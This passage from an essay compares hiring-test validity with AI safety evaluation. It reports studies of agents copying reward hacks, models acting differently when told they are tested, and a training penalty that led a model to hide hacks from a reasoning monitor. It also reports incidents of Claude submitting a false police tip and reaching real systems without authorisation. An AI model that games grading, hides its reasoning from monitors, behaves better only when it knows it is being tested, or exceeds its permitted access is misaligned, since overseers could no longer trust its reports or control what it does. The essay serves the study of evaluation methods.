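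The pharmacy could do something similar with Tom. He may count deliveries carefully because he cares about the patients or because he cares about his manager's opinion. Suppose he came to believe that the manager valued only speed. If he kept counting carefully, that would suggest he cared about the patients, and if he stopped, it would suggest he had been doing it for the manager.

This is much closer to what construct-validity theorists want than a total over 37 behaviours. The team had a definite idea of reward-seeking and changed only the beliefs that should matter to it. The result could have contradicted that idea, since the later versions might have sided with users. Greater capability doesn't obviously explain the trend, because a more capable model could serve users as well as it serves graders.

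The model in the experiment may have sided with the grader out of a habit of following whatever standard applies to the work, without any desire for reward. Beliefs that researchers instil may also affect a model differently from beliefs it picks up in ordinary training. The result comes from one training run of one model, so it can't show how common reward-seeking is in released models.

Even so, reward-seeking currently looks like a better candidate for a real disposition than general misalignment does. The general factor fairly describes how models differ on tests, and a company can reasonably report that its model did well across them. But nobody has shown that a single disposition produces those results, so a good overall score is a poor reason to skip separate tests for deception, privacy or resistance to being shut down.

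## Whether a prediction survives changed conditions

As long as the pharmacy hires similar people for the same stockroom, the two camps would make much the same forecast about who will do well. In practice, they differ mainly when the applicants or the job change. Construct-validity theorists expect an unexplained correlation to fail without warning. People who think prediction is enough reply that the pharmacy can measure the correlation again.

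### A score made of two attributes

Suppose the pharmacy's test measures carefulness (A) and willingness to go along with colleagues (B) in equal parts. The two attributes are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The score is

score = (A + B) / √2

where dividing by √2 gives the score a standard deviation of 1 too. In the stockroom, each standard deviation of A raises performance by .4 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of B raises it by .1. The test's correlation with performance is therefore (.4 + .1) / √2 = .35.

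The pharmacy then uses the same test to hire auditors, who check other people's counts. Carefulness matters as much as before, but an auditor who goes along with colleagues lets their mistakes through, so B's weight is now −.3. The correlation falls to (.4 − .3) / √2 = .07.

| Job | Weight of A | Weight of B | Validity of the score | Validity of A alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stockroom worker | .4 | .1 | .35 | .40 |
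| Auditor | .4 | −.3 | .07 | .40 |

If 100 people applied for 20 jobs and half of them would be good at the work, an employer using the test would hire about 14 good stockroom workers but only about 11 good auditors, compared with 10 in either job by lottery.

A manager who knew what went into the score could predict this problem and score only the carefulness items, but knowing only the .35 correlation would give them no reason to expect it. Another test might have reached .35 in the stockroom by measuring carefulness alone, a little inaccurately, and it would have worked just as well for auditors. If the pharmacy has kept only the total score and the correlation, it can't use the stockroom data to determine which of the two tests it has.

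Besides knowing the components, the manager has to know that going along with colleagues makes people worse auditors. If she assumed that B's weight would stay at .1, she would forecast .35 and be as wrong as everyone else. The example also depends on B becoming harmful. If B had merely stopped mattering, validity would have been .28, and the pharmacy might never have noticed the difference. Still, the 2007 meta-analysis gives an expected range of .13 to .39 for true validity across most settings, so large differences between two jobs are plausible.

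### A new workplace, or new workmates

Whetzel and Reeder (2016) report in *Why Some Situational Judgment Tests Fail To Predict Job Performance* that a test occasionally fails to predict performance among an employer's own staff, even when its developers have worked hard to follow the recommended methods. They attribute most of these failures to implicit trait policies, which are people's beliefs about which traits help at work. If they are right, a test that rewards agreeable answers could easily fail in a job where agreeableness doesn't help.

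Some of these failures are probably bad luck. If the true correlation is .20, a study of 100 workers has only about an even chance of finding a statistically significant result. An employer who gets a null result from a study that size can't tell whether the test has stopped working or the sample was too small.

Moving a test to another country is a bigger change, because effective behaviour towards a boss or a customer may differ between cultures. Lievens (2006), in *International situational judgment tests*, found very little research on moving the tests between countries, even though employers increasingly wanted selection methods that worked in several countries.

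AI models can change far more than people do when their surroundings change. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. AI agents received programming problems with one faulty automated test that correct code would fail. An agent could submit honest code and fail, report the faulty test, or break the instructions by writing code just to pass it.

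Seven percent of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated when working alone. Vaid then put copies of the same model, under the same rule against cheating, in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In another experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record. The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated.

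| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |

When the models see no cheats, GPT-4.1 looks slightly safer than Terra, though each figure is based on 78 agents and the difference could be chance. When they see one cheat, GPT-4.1 is clearly worse. So a company that tested the models without showing them any cheats could have picked the wrong one for a team and badly underestimated how often it would cheat.

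An evaluator who concluded from the 7% that Luna was basically honest would have made the same mistake as one who simply expected the 7% to continue. Knowing who made a model doesn't help much either. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites a study by Hu and others in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

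Knowing why the agents copied would have helped. They may have treated the accepted label as permission. When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Among agents who were shown no cheat, 30 of 68 cheated when one sentence told them that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. But permission can't fully explain the copying, because most agents still copied after the reversal. The record also showed them code that passed a test honest code always failed.

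Deployment simulation, OpenAI's method of replaying old conversations with a new model, might not catch a change like this. If the old model never worked in a team, none of its conversations include a teammate cheating. Williams and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence that the forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what models can do or have access to.

### Knowing that it is a test

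Job applicants always know they are taking a test, and many try to look good. If this raises every applicant's score by two points, the pharmacy still hires the same people, and the correlation between scores and performance doesn't change. But faking reduces validity when some people do it more than others for reasons unrelated to how well they would do the job.

Nguyen, Biderman and McDaniel (2005), in *Effects of Response Instructions on Faking a Situational Judgment Test*, had 203 students take a test twice, once honestly and once as if applying for a customer service job. On questions about what they would do, faking raised scores by .34 standard deviations for students who answered honestly first and .15 for those who faked first. On a personality questionnaire, faking raised the five trait scores by .26 to 1.0 standard deviations.

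On should-do questions, the students showed no clear sign of faking. Their average score fell from about 21 points the first time they took the test to about 19 the second time, whichever instructions came first. Boredom may explain the drop. If should-do questions measure knowledge, we would expect to see no clear faking, because a person can't pretend to know the best answer.

Students in an experiment have nothing at stake, so evidence from real selection matters more. *Effects of response instructions on situational judgment test performance* compares 946 doctors already in residency training, who took a test for their own development, with 275 applicants for residency places. The applicants scored higher after allowing for differences in the instructions. This may be because the two groups differed in ability, but the applicants also had a much stronger reason to present themselves well.

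The best evidence on validity is still the medical college experiment by Lievens, Sackett and Buyse. In earlier studies with little at stake, average scores differed depending on whether people were asked what they should do or what they would do. That difference disappeared among these 2,184 candidates, who were taking a real test, perhaps because those asked what they would do answered with what they thought they should do. The would-do version still predicted performance as well as the should-do version. A test can apparently still predict performance when pressure changes how people choose their answers.

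Changed conditions are a greater concern with AI models, partly because evaluators often want to know how often a model will misbehave, not just which model is better. If every model behaves well only when it notices a test, the models' ranking may stay the same, but every predicted rate of misbehavior will be too low.

Williams and colleagues measured how easily a model can recognise a test. They gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own conversations and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of those from real use. The main clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions. Some of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

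This measures what GPT-5.2 can recognise when asked, not what it notices while working. In alignment tests, the model wrote in its reasoning that someone was testing its alignment in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% in real use. It may also have noticed without writing so. Rates of awareness in simulated deployments were much closer to those in real use, within a factor of 2.6 on all three measures the team tried. This is one of the strongest arguments for simulating deployments, and it doesn't require identifying a disposition.

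Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. Chupilkin (2026, *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*) asked 20 models to act as a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military casualties, and economic cost. Each model rated every scenario ten times as written and ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added.

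The extra sentence lowered the average willingness score by 13.43 points, from 20.72 to 7.29. All 20 models' scores fell, by amounts ranging from 5.41 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 26.77 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Because the drops differed so much, an evaluator could not recover the original scores by adding the same number to each. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went from above average to 0.06, almost the lowest possible score, so an evaluator who saw only the second set of answers would have ranked it among the least warlike.

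The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. The chance of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12 with it. This was mostly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support, and there is no clear evidence that they gave civilians more weight overall. The makeup of the score changed here, whereas in the pharmacy example only the job did. So an evaluator who had worked out how a model makes these decisions during an obvious test might be wrong about how it makes them elsewhere.

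Chupilkin's sentence is unusually blunt, though, and it mentions human values. Some models may have treated it as an instruction to apply those values, which is different from behaving better because someone is watching. The experiment also compares two sets of hypothetical answers, so it can't show which set is closer to what the models would do when making real decisions.

### Training on the test

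Coaching can also raise people's scores. Lievens, Buyse and colleagues (2012), in *The effects of coaching on situational judgment tests in high-stakes selection*, estimated a gain of about half a standard deviation in a real selection process. On the pharmacy's test, that is 2 points out of 30.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the coaching changed, which an employer can't tell from a 2-point rise alone. Messick distinguished three possible effects in 1981. Coaching might raise the score without improving the skill, which makes the score misleading. It might remove nerves or confusion about the format, which makes the score more accurate. Or it might teach the skill itself, in which case the higher score is deserved.

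In *Effects of Organizationally Endorsed Coaching on Performance and Validity*, Stemig, Sackett and Lievens (2015) studied 1,085 people taking Belgium's medical school entrance exam, which included a situational judgment test of interpersonal skills. Candidates who had attended a university's free information session scored .51 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't, and those who had done the exercises in the official brochure scored .39 higher. Allowing for school performance and parents' education reduced these differences only slightly. Candidates with paid tutors scored .19 lower than the rest.

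The team concluded that coaching mostly raised scores without improving skill, because only the brochure exercises clearly predicted better grades in later courses on interpersonal skills. They suspect that even this reflects the kind of student who reads brochures. But grades were available for only 154 students, and those who had attended information sessions got grades about a third of a standard deviation higher, which just missed statistical significance. Some of the coaching may therefore have improved their skills.

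The test's correlation with those grades was .169, or .153 after the team controlled for coaching. If coaching had been adding a lot of noise to the scores, controlling for it should have raised the correlation. The sample is too small to be sure, but there is good reason to expect coaching to lower validity only slightly. If half of the pharmacy's applicants gained half a standard deviation from coaching that taught them nothing useful, the variance of the scores would rise by only about 6%, and a validity of .26 would fall to .25.

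The effect on individuals is much larger. If the pharmacy hires the top fifth of applicants, it takes about 27% of those who were coached and about 13% of equally able applicants who weren't. An employer watching only the correlation would barely notice this difference. In Belgium, candidates with better educated parents were more likely to attend even the free coaching sessions.

Training can change a model much more than a brochure changes a student. Many safety checks examine the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because this reasoning often shows that the model is taking a shortcut. If a developer penalises such reasoning during training, the model could learn to leave its shortcuts out of the reasoning but keep taking them.

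*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar case at Google, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached a model's written reasoning during a training run. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

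Counting suspicious words would have made hacking appear to have fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46.

Even a monitor that caught every hack the model mentioned would have become misleading. For every 100 hacks the model mentioned, there were about 113 in total at the start and about 157 by the end. Training on the measure broke what had been a real relation between the measure and the behaviour.

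This was a small run that did not produce any of Google's released models, and the 26% figure is based on indirect signs of hacking. But in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them in the first run. Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. That policy depends on a claim about cause and effect, because the original correlation between mentioning hacks and hacking did not show what the penalty would do.

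### Checking again

One reply is that nobody should expect a correlation to last forever. The pharmacy can test its auditors, wait for their performance ratings and calculate a new correlation. OpenAI already checks its forecasts after each release. Both can stop relying on an old forecast without knowing why it failed.

This works well if outcomes arrive quickly and mistakes do little harm, and AI companies have a big advantage over employers because they can collect outcomes much faster. The pharmacy would need performance ratings for about 90 auditors to have an 80% chance of telling a validity of .07 from the expected .35. If it hires 20 a year, that takes more than four years, and the job may have changed again by then. OpenAI's forecast for emotional reliance was too low by a factor of three. A sample of 100,000 graded replies would be enough to detect an error that large, and a popular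 service produces that many replies in minutes.

But a check after release can only find harm that has begun. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of containing one, but a service with 10 million conversations a day would have about one a day. The company could fix the problem and apologise if the failure were a rude reply, but finding out on the first day would be too late if the model had helped someone to make a biological weapon.

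Misbehaviour can also spread faster than anyone checks for it. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the planted agent cheated, and 30% did three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw one went on to cheat.

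Some decisions can't be reversed. A company that lets people download a model can't take back the copies if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

Evaluators can avoid some of this by testing under the new conditions before relying on the old result. The pharmacy could hire its first auditors by interview, give them the test too, and see whether it would have picked the good ones. An AI company could run its agents in teams on a closed system, and Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see one another's graded work. This is still prediction without a construct. But real use could differ from a test in more ways than anyone can try, so an evaluator needs some idea of what makes models misbehave to decide which to try first.

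### Whether naming a construct has helped

The two-attribute example shows how knowing a test's components could improve a forecast, but cases where it has done so are much harder to find. For a fair trial, researchers would take tests with known validities at one employer, ask people to forecast their validities at another, and tell only half of the forecasters what each test measures. The 2010 meta-analysis by Christian and colleagues compared average validities for different kinds of test, which doesn't show that an employer who knows what kind of test it is using can predict when the test will stop working.

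There is also evidence that a test can keep predicting in new settings without a coherent construct. For example, the developers of the biodata questionnaire for supervisors that Rothstein's team reported on kept items that worked across organisations, without needing a theory of what those items had in common. This selection would tend to remove an item that helps prediction in one workplace and hurts it in another, like the B items on the pharmacy's test. It protects an employer only against the kinds of variation in the developers' data, but 79 organisations cover many of them.

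The clearest success for theory concerns faking. McDaniel and Nguyen argued that should-do questions would be harder to fake because they measure knowledge, and a later experiment by Nguyen and colleagues mostly supported this. But the forecast was about scores, not about how well they predict performance, and the would-do version still predicted performance well in medical admissions.

With AI models, the useful theories have mostly been about the circumstances a model is in. Vaid predicted from research on human groups that a cheat would spread more if the record marked it as accepted. It did, but rejected cheats were also copied often, which the theory gave less reason to expect. *Why do models task game* (2026), a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's willingness to game a task depends on what it believes about oversight, how capable it thinks the grader is, and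 whether it gets points for partial success. An evaluator who knew this would retest the model before giving it a weaker grader, while one who had only a score for general misalignment would not know to do so.

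## Whether the predicted outcome is itself well measured

Checking a test against outcomes works only if the outcomes are measured well. People who think a test can be justified by prediction alone, without saying what it measures, must still say what it predicts, and "job performance" is as much a construct as conscientiousness is. Critics therefore object that relying on prediction moves the construct problem from the test to the outcome.

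### What a supervisor's rating measures

Researchers raise the observed correlation of .20 to .26 because supervisors often disagree about the same worker. They assume a reliability of .60, which means that about 60% of the variation in ratings reflects differences supervisors would agree on, and the other 40% is noise. A reliability of .50 would give a corrected correlation of .28, and a reliability of .80 would give .22.

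This correction adjusts only for disagreement among supervisors. If they all overrate Tom because he is good company, their agreement makes the ratings look more reliable, and the correction does not remove their shared error.

Suppose that 30% of the variation in ratings comes from how well people work, 30% from how much supervisors like them and 40% from noise, and that good workers are no more likeable than bad ones. Three very different tests would then produce the same published figures:

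| Correlation with quality of work | Correlation with likeability | Observed correlation with ratings | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| .37 | 0 | .20 | .26 |
| .18 | .18 | .20 | .26 |
| 0 | .37 | .20 | .26 |

The test in the bottom row is useless for finding people who work well, but it is probably unrealistically extreme, since situational judgment tests also correlate with ability and have predicted medical students' grades. Something like the middle row is plausible, because would-do tests correlate .37 with agreeableness, and tests of interpersonal skills predicted ratings of technical work at least as well as they predicted ratings of how people treated each other.

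Ratings can also reflect group membership. Suppose the test is fair, but supervisors rate workers from outside the area 0.3 standard deviations lower than locals for the same work. Outsiders who scored 24 on the test will then get lower ratings than locals who scored 24. An employer checking the test for fairness would wrongly conclude that it overpredicts outsiders' performance, because the bias is in the ratings. If the employer built an empirical key from those ratings, the key might give credit for answers because locals prefer them.

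The pharmacy could count stock errors or missed shifts instead. These counts depend less on whom the supervisor likes, but each covers only part of the job. Error counts also depend on the shift, since a worker on a quiet shift handles fewer deliveries and so makes fewer errors. To choose what to count and how to combine the counts, the manager needs some idea of what good work is.

### When the outcome is what the employer wants

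A decision-maker may care about the measured outcome itself. If the pharmacy's problem is that people miss shifts, a test that predicts missed shifts is useful without any theory of performance. Even a rating can be worth predicting for its own sake. If a manager wants staff whom the supervisors will be glad to keep, likeability is part of what she is hiring for.

I think this reply is sound as far as it goes, but it limits what the employer can say.

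A pharmacy that hires on predicted supervisor ratings can't claim to have hired the people who do the best work. If those ratings reflect supervisors' dislike of outsiders, no employer could defend predicting them by saying that the dislike is real.

This reply works better for many AI safety outcomes than for job performance. We can check the logs to see whether GPT-5.4 looked up a price before claiming to have done so, but whether it encouraged unhealthy emotional reliance is a matter of judgment. In both cases the measured outcome is a response that fits a description, and nobody followed up with the users to see whether it hurt them.

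Medical researchers have a similar problem when they measure blood pressure instead of waiting years for heart attacks. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, borrows their rule that a substitute measure supports claims about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the people concerned.

### One grader for the forecast and the outcome

In OpenAI's simulation study, GPT-5 graded both the simulated replies and the real ones, using the same instructions. This makes the two rates comparable, but anything the grader misses is missing from both. If GPT-5 caught only half of the lies about tools, the true rate for GPT-5.4 would have been about 414 per 100,000 replies, and the forecast of 198 would still have been close to the measured rate of 207. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier safety documents, and they acknowledge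 that the graders may be imperfect.

False alarms distort the measured rate more when the behaviour is rare. The forecast and measured rates of helping with violent wrongdoing were both 15.9 per 100,000. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would account for 10 of those 15.9 cases. If the real rate then doubled, the measured rate would rise by only 37%. A steady rate of false alarms is also easy to forecast, so it can make a forecasting method look better than it is.

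A new model might also be better than its predecessor at misleading the grader. Both the forecast and the measured outcome would then be too low, and OpenAI would appear to have correctly predicted an improvement that hadn't happened. For the categories that involve misleading users, the graders also read the model's private reasoning, which helps only as long as the reasoning reveals what the model is doing. When the team hid the reasoning from graders in the forecasts based on public conversations, the average error for these categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the graders may not depend heavily on the reasoning yet.

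The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has the same weakness. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind more often than about once in 35,000 replies, and an audit of roughly 700,000 real replies found none. But they assumed the audit would catch any new kind that occurred at least ten times in the sample. If the audit can't detect some kind of misbehaviour, it will miss that kind both before and after release, and the prediction will appear correct.

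Someone therefore has to check the grader by other means, such as reading replies that it passed. If the grader misses half of the lies about tools, a person who reads 1,000 of those replies should find about two lies. To find two examples of a behaviour a hundred times rarer, they would have to read about 100,000. Planting replies that contain known lies and counting how many the grader flags would take less time, but this works only for the kinds of lie that someone has thought of.

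### Incidents that nobody noticed

Outside researchers mostly can't grade a company's conversations, so they often have to rely on lists of incidents, which include only those that somebody noticed and reported.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases in which the company's AI model, Claude, did things it should not have done on real websites. Claude submitted sensitive forms, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee.

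According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records, and nobody forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it on October 7, when Anthropic told them.

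If Anthropic hadn't looked, probably nobody would have counted this incident. The company describes the impact of the cases it has identified to date as minimal, which may well be right, but that assessment can't cover cases it hasn't identified. It also withholds the names of the organisations, partly at their request, which makes the cases harder for outsiders to check.

A count of incidents can rise just because a company searches harder. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it came across transcripts the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from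 January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

That search is much better than the ones behind most incident lists. But a search that missed half of such incidents would still find all four known ones about 6% of the time, so finding them again is only moderate evidence that there are no others. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage flagged, so it may share some blind spots with the models it was reviewing.

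These counts are a poor criterion for comparing companies. In September, according to Fortune, OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in its models. Comparing that number with Anthropic's would give little evidence of whose models behave better, because the totals depend on how hard each company searched, what it counted and how much people used its models. Even a test that predicted incident counts perfectly might mostly predict which companies look for incidents.

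### Applicants and models with no record

Some outcomes are missing because of the test. In the earlier example, about 37 of the pharmacy's 80 rejected applicants would have done the job well, but the pharmacy has no performance ratings for any of them.

AI companies lose evidence in the same way. Suppose a company withholds a new model because it often deceived people in tests. That may be the right decision, but without a record of public use, nobody can check whether the tests were right about the model. If the company later releases a different model, that model's record won't show whether the tests were right about the first one.

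If a company releases only the models that pass, and those models behave well, the tests may be working, or the rejected models might have behaved just as well. An employer could check its own test by hiring a few low scorers at random, though some would be bad hires. Releasing a seemingly deceptive model to see how it behaves would be much harder to justify. A company could use the model internally under close monitoring, but employees who know the model is suspect may give it different tasks and watch it more carefully than the public would.

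Acting on a forecast has a similar effect. If OpenAI had added a safeguard because it expected GPT-5.4 to lie about tools more often, and the safeguard had worked, the forecast would have looked badly wrong. A company can avoid this confusion by making a second forecast for the model with the safeguard, but it still won't know whether the original forecast was accurate.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

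Even a perfect grader with access to every conversation can't measure something that hasn't appeared in the sample. If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* conversations is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, this gives:

| Conversations | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
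| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 30 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 100 | almost 100% |

The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. If a million simulated conversations contain no failures, the 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that result would occur only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = .05 for *n* = 1,000,000 gives about 3 per million, so the result is compatible with as many as 3,000 failures in a billion conversations. If the grader would miss half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6 per million. To lower the bound to one in 10 million, a company would need about 30 million simulated conversations with no failures, and those conversations would have to resemble real use.

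Kaur calculates how far a clean result, meaning a test with no failures, should shift the odds from a model failing at a given rate towards it failing at half that rate. If the given rate is 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts shifts the odds by a factor of about 14. If it is 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3. If it is one in 10 million, even a million conversations without a failure would shift the odds by a factor of 1.05. Clean results are therefore good evidence about common misbehaviour but almost none about the rarest kinds.

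Kaur's calculation also shows why skilled attempts to provoke a failure can be more informative than a large sample. If testers could provoke the failure in a dangerous model 90% of the time and in a safe one 10% of the time, a single unsuccessful attempt would multiply the odds that the model is safe by nine. But those percentages are invented, and to estimate them the testers would need models already known to be dangerous or safe. Without such models, they can't tell whether an attempt was unsuccessful because the model is safe or because they didn't try the right thing.

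### Extrapolating from behaviour that is less rare

Another approach is to estimate how close a model comes to failing and extrapolate. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so one that refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times might comply on the next attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability of compliance for each request in a test set, then uses the ten riskiest requests to forecast how risky the worst request would be in a much larger set.

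The pattern they rely on is easiest to see with invented numbers:

| Riskiest request out of | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 180 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 50 | Forecast |

The measured chances are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the size of the exponent shrank by a quarter, from 4 to 3, when the number of requests grew tenfold. The forecast assumes that it will keep shrinking by a quarter with each further tenfold increase, to 2.25 and then about 1.7.

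Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest request would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. This is accurate enough to warn a developer that a problem is likely to appear, but too rough to set a precise limit on risk.

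The predicted outcome was also narrower than the harm people worry about. To save computing time, most of these tests measured the chance that the model would write one particular sentence of instructions. For power-seeking and self-preservation, the team used multiple-choice questions, and they warn that the answers might not match what a model does when it can respond freely. The larger "deployments" were more requests from the same generator, at most about a thousand times as many as in the test. Predicting from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones would require extrapolating a millionfold, and the people making those real requests may change their approach when the model refuses.

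Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a way to estimate the probabilities from fewer answers. They alter a model's internal numbers to make it less safe, collect its answers, and weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the altered model's. If 50 of 500 answers are harmful and the original model was a thousand times less likely to write each one, the estimate is 50 × .001 / 500, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need tens of thousands of answers to measure a rate that low with any precision.

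Their results show how much a single attempt can miss. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. Small rewordings could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The team could check its estimates because harmful answers were common enough to observe through repeated sampling, but the failures a company most needs to estimate will be too rare for that.

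Extrapolation also fails if real use includes something the test set lacks. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), which proposes training agents so that their worst failures are easier to forecast, finds that forecasts tend to be too low when the tests lack a rare kind of input. Evaluators could add inputs chosen to cause severe failures, but the paper warns that provoking many such failures may be dangerous.

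### Harm that has never happened

No AI model has yet killed millions of people, so no test can have been shown to correlate with that outcome. Calculating a correlation requires dividing by the standard deviation of the outcome, which is zero if every model has a record of zero, so the correlation is undefined. The record is also a poor way to distinguish between forecasts. If one evaluator put the risk at one in a billion conversations and another at one in a trillion, both forecasts would look almost equally good after a hundred million conversations without a catastrophe.

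Evaluators can break a catastrophe into steps and measure some of them. For a biological attack, they could estimate how often people ask a model for help, how often the model gives it, and how much that help improves a novice's laboratory work. They would still have to make assumptions about how the steps combine, and they can't test the last step by letting someone carry out the attack. This approach requires a theory of how the harm would come about, but the theory doesn't necessarily have to assume that the model has a disposition to cause it.

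Evaluators have to use milder behaviour as a stand-in for harm that a model might cause on its own initiative. Anthropic calls most of the actions in its October report "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't complete a task. The company can check its forecasts against how often this happens. But a lower count means Claude is also less likely to get around a restriction that protects lives only if the same tendency produces both behaviours, and evaluators can't establish that from a record that contains only the milder cases.
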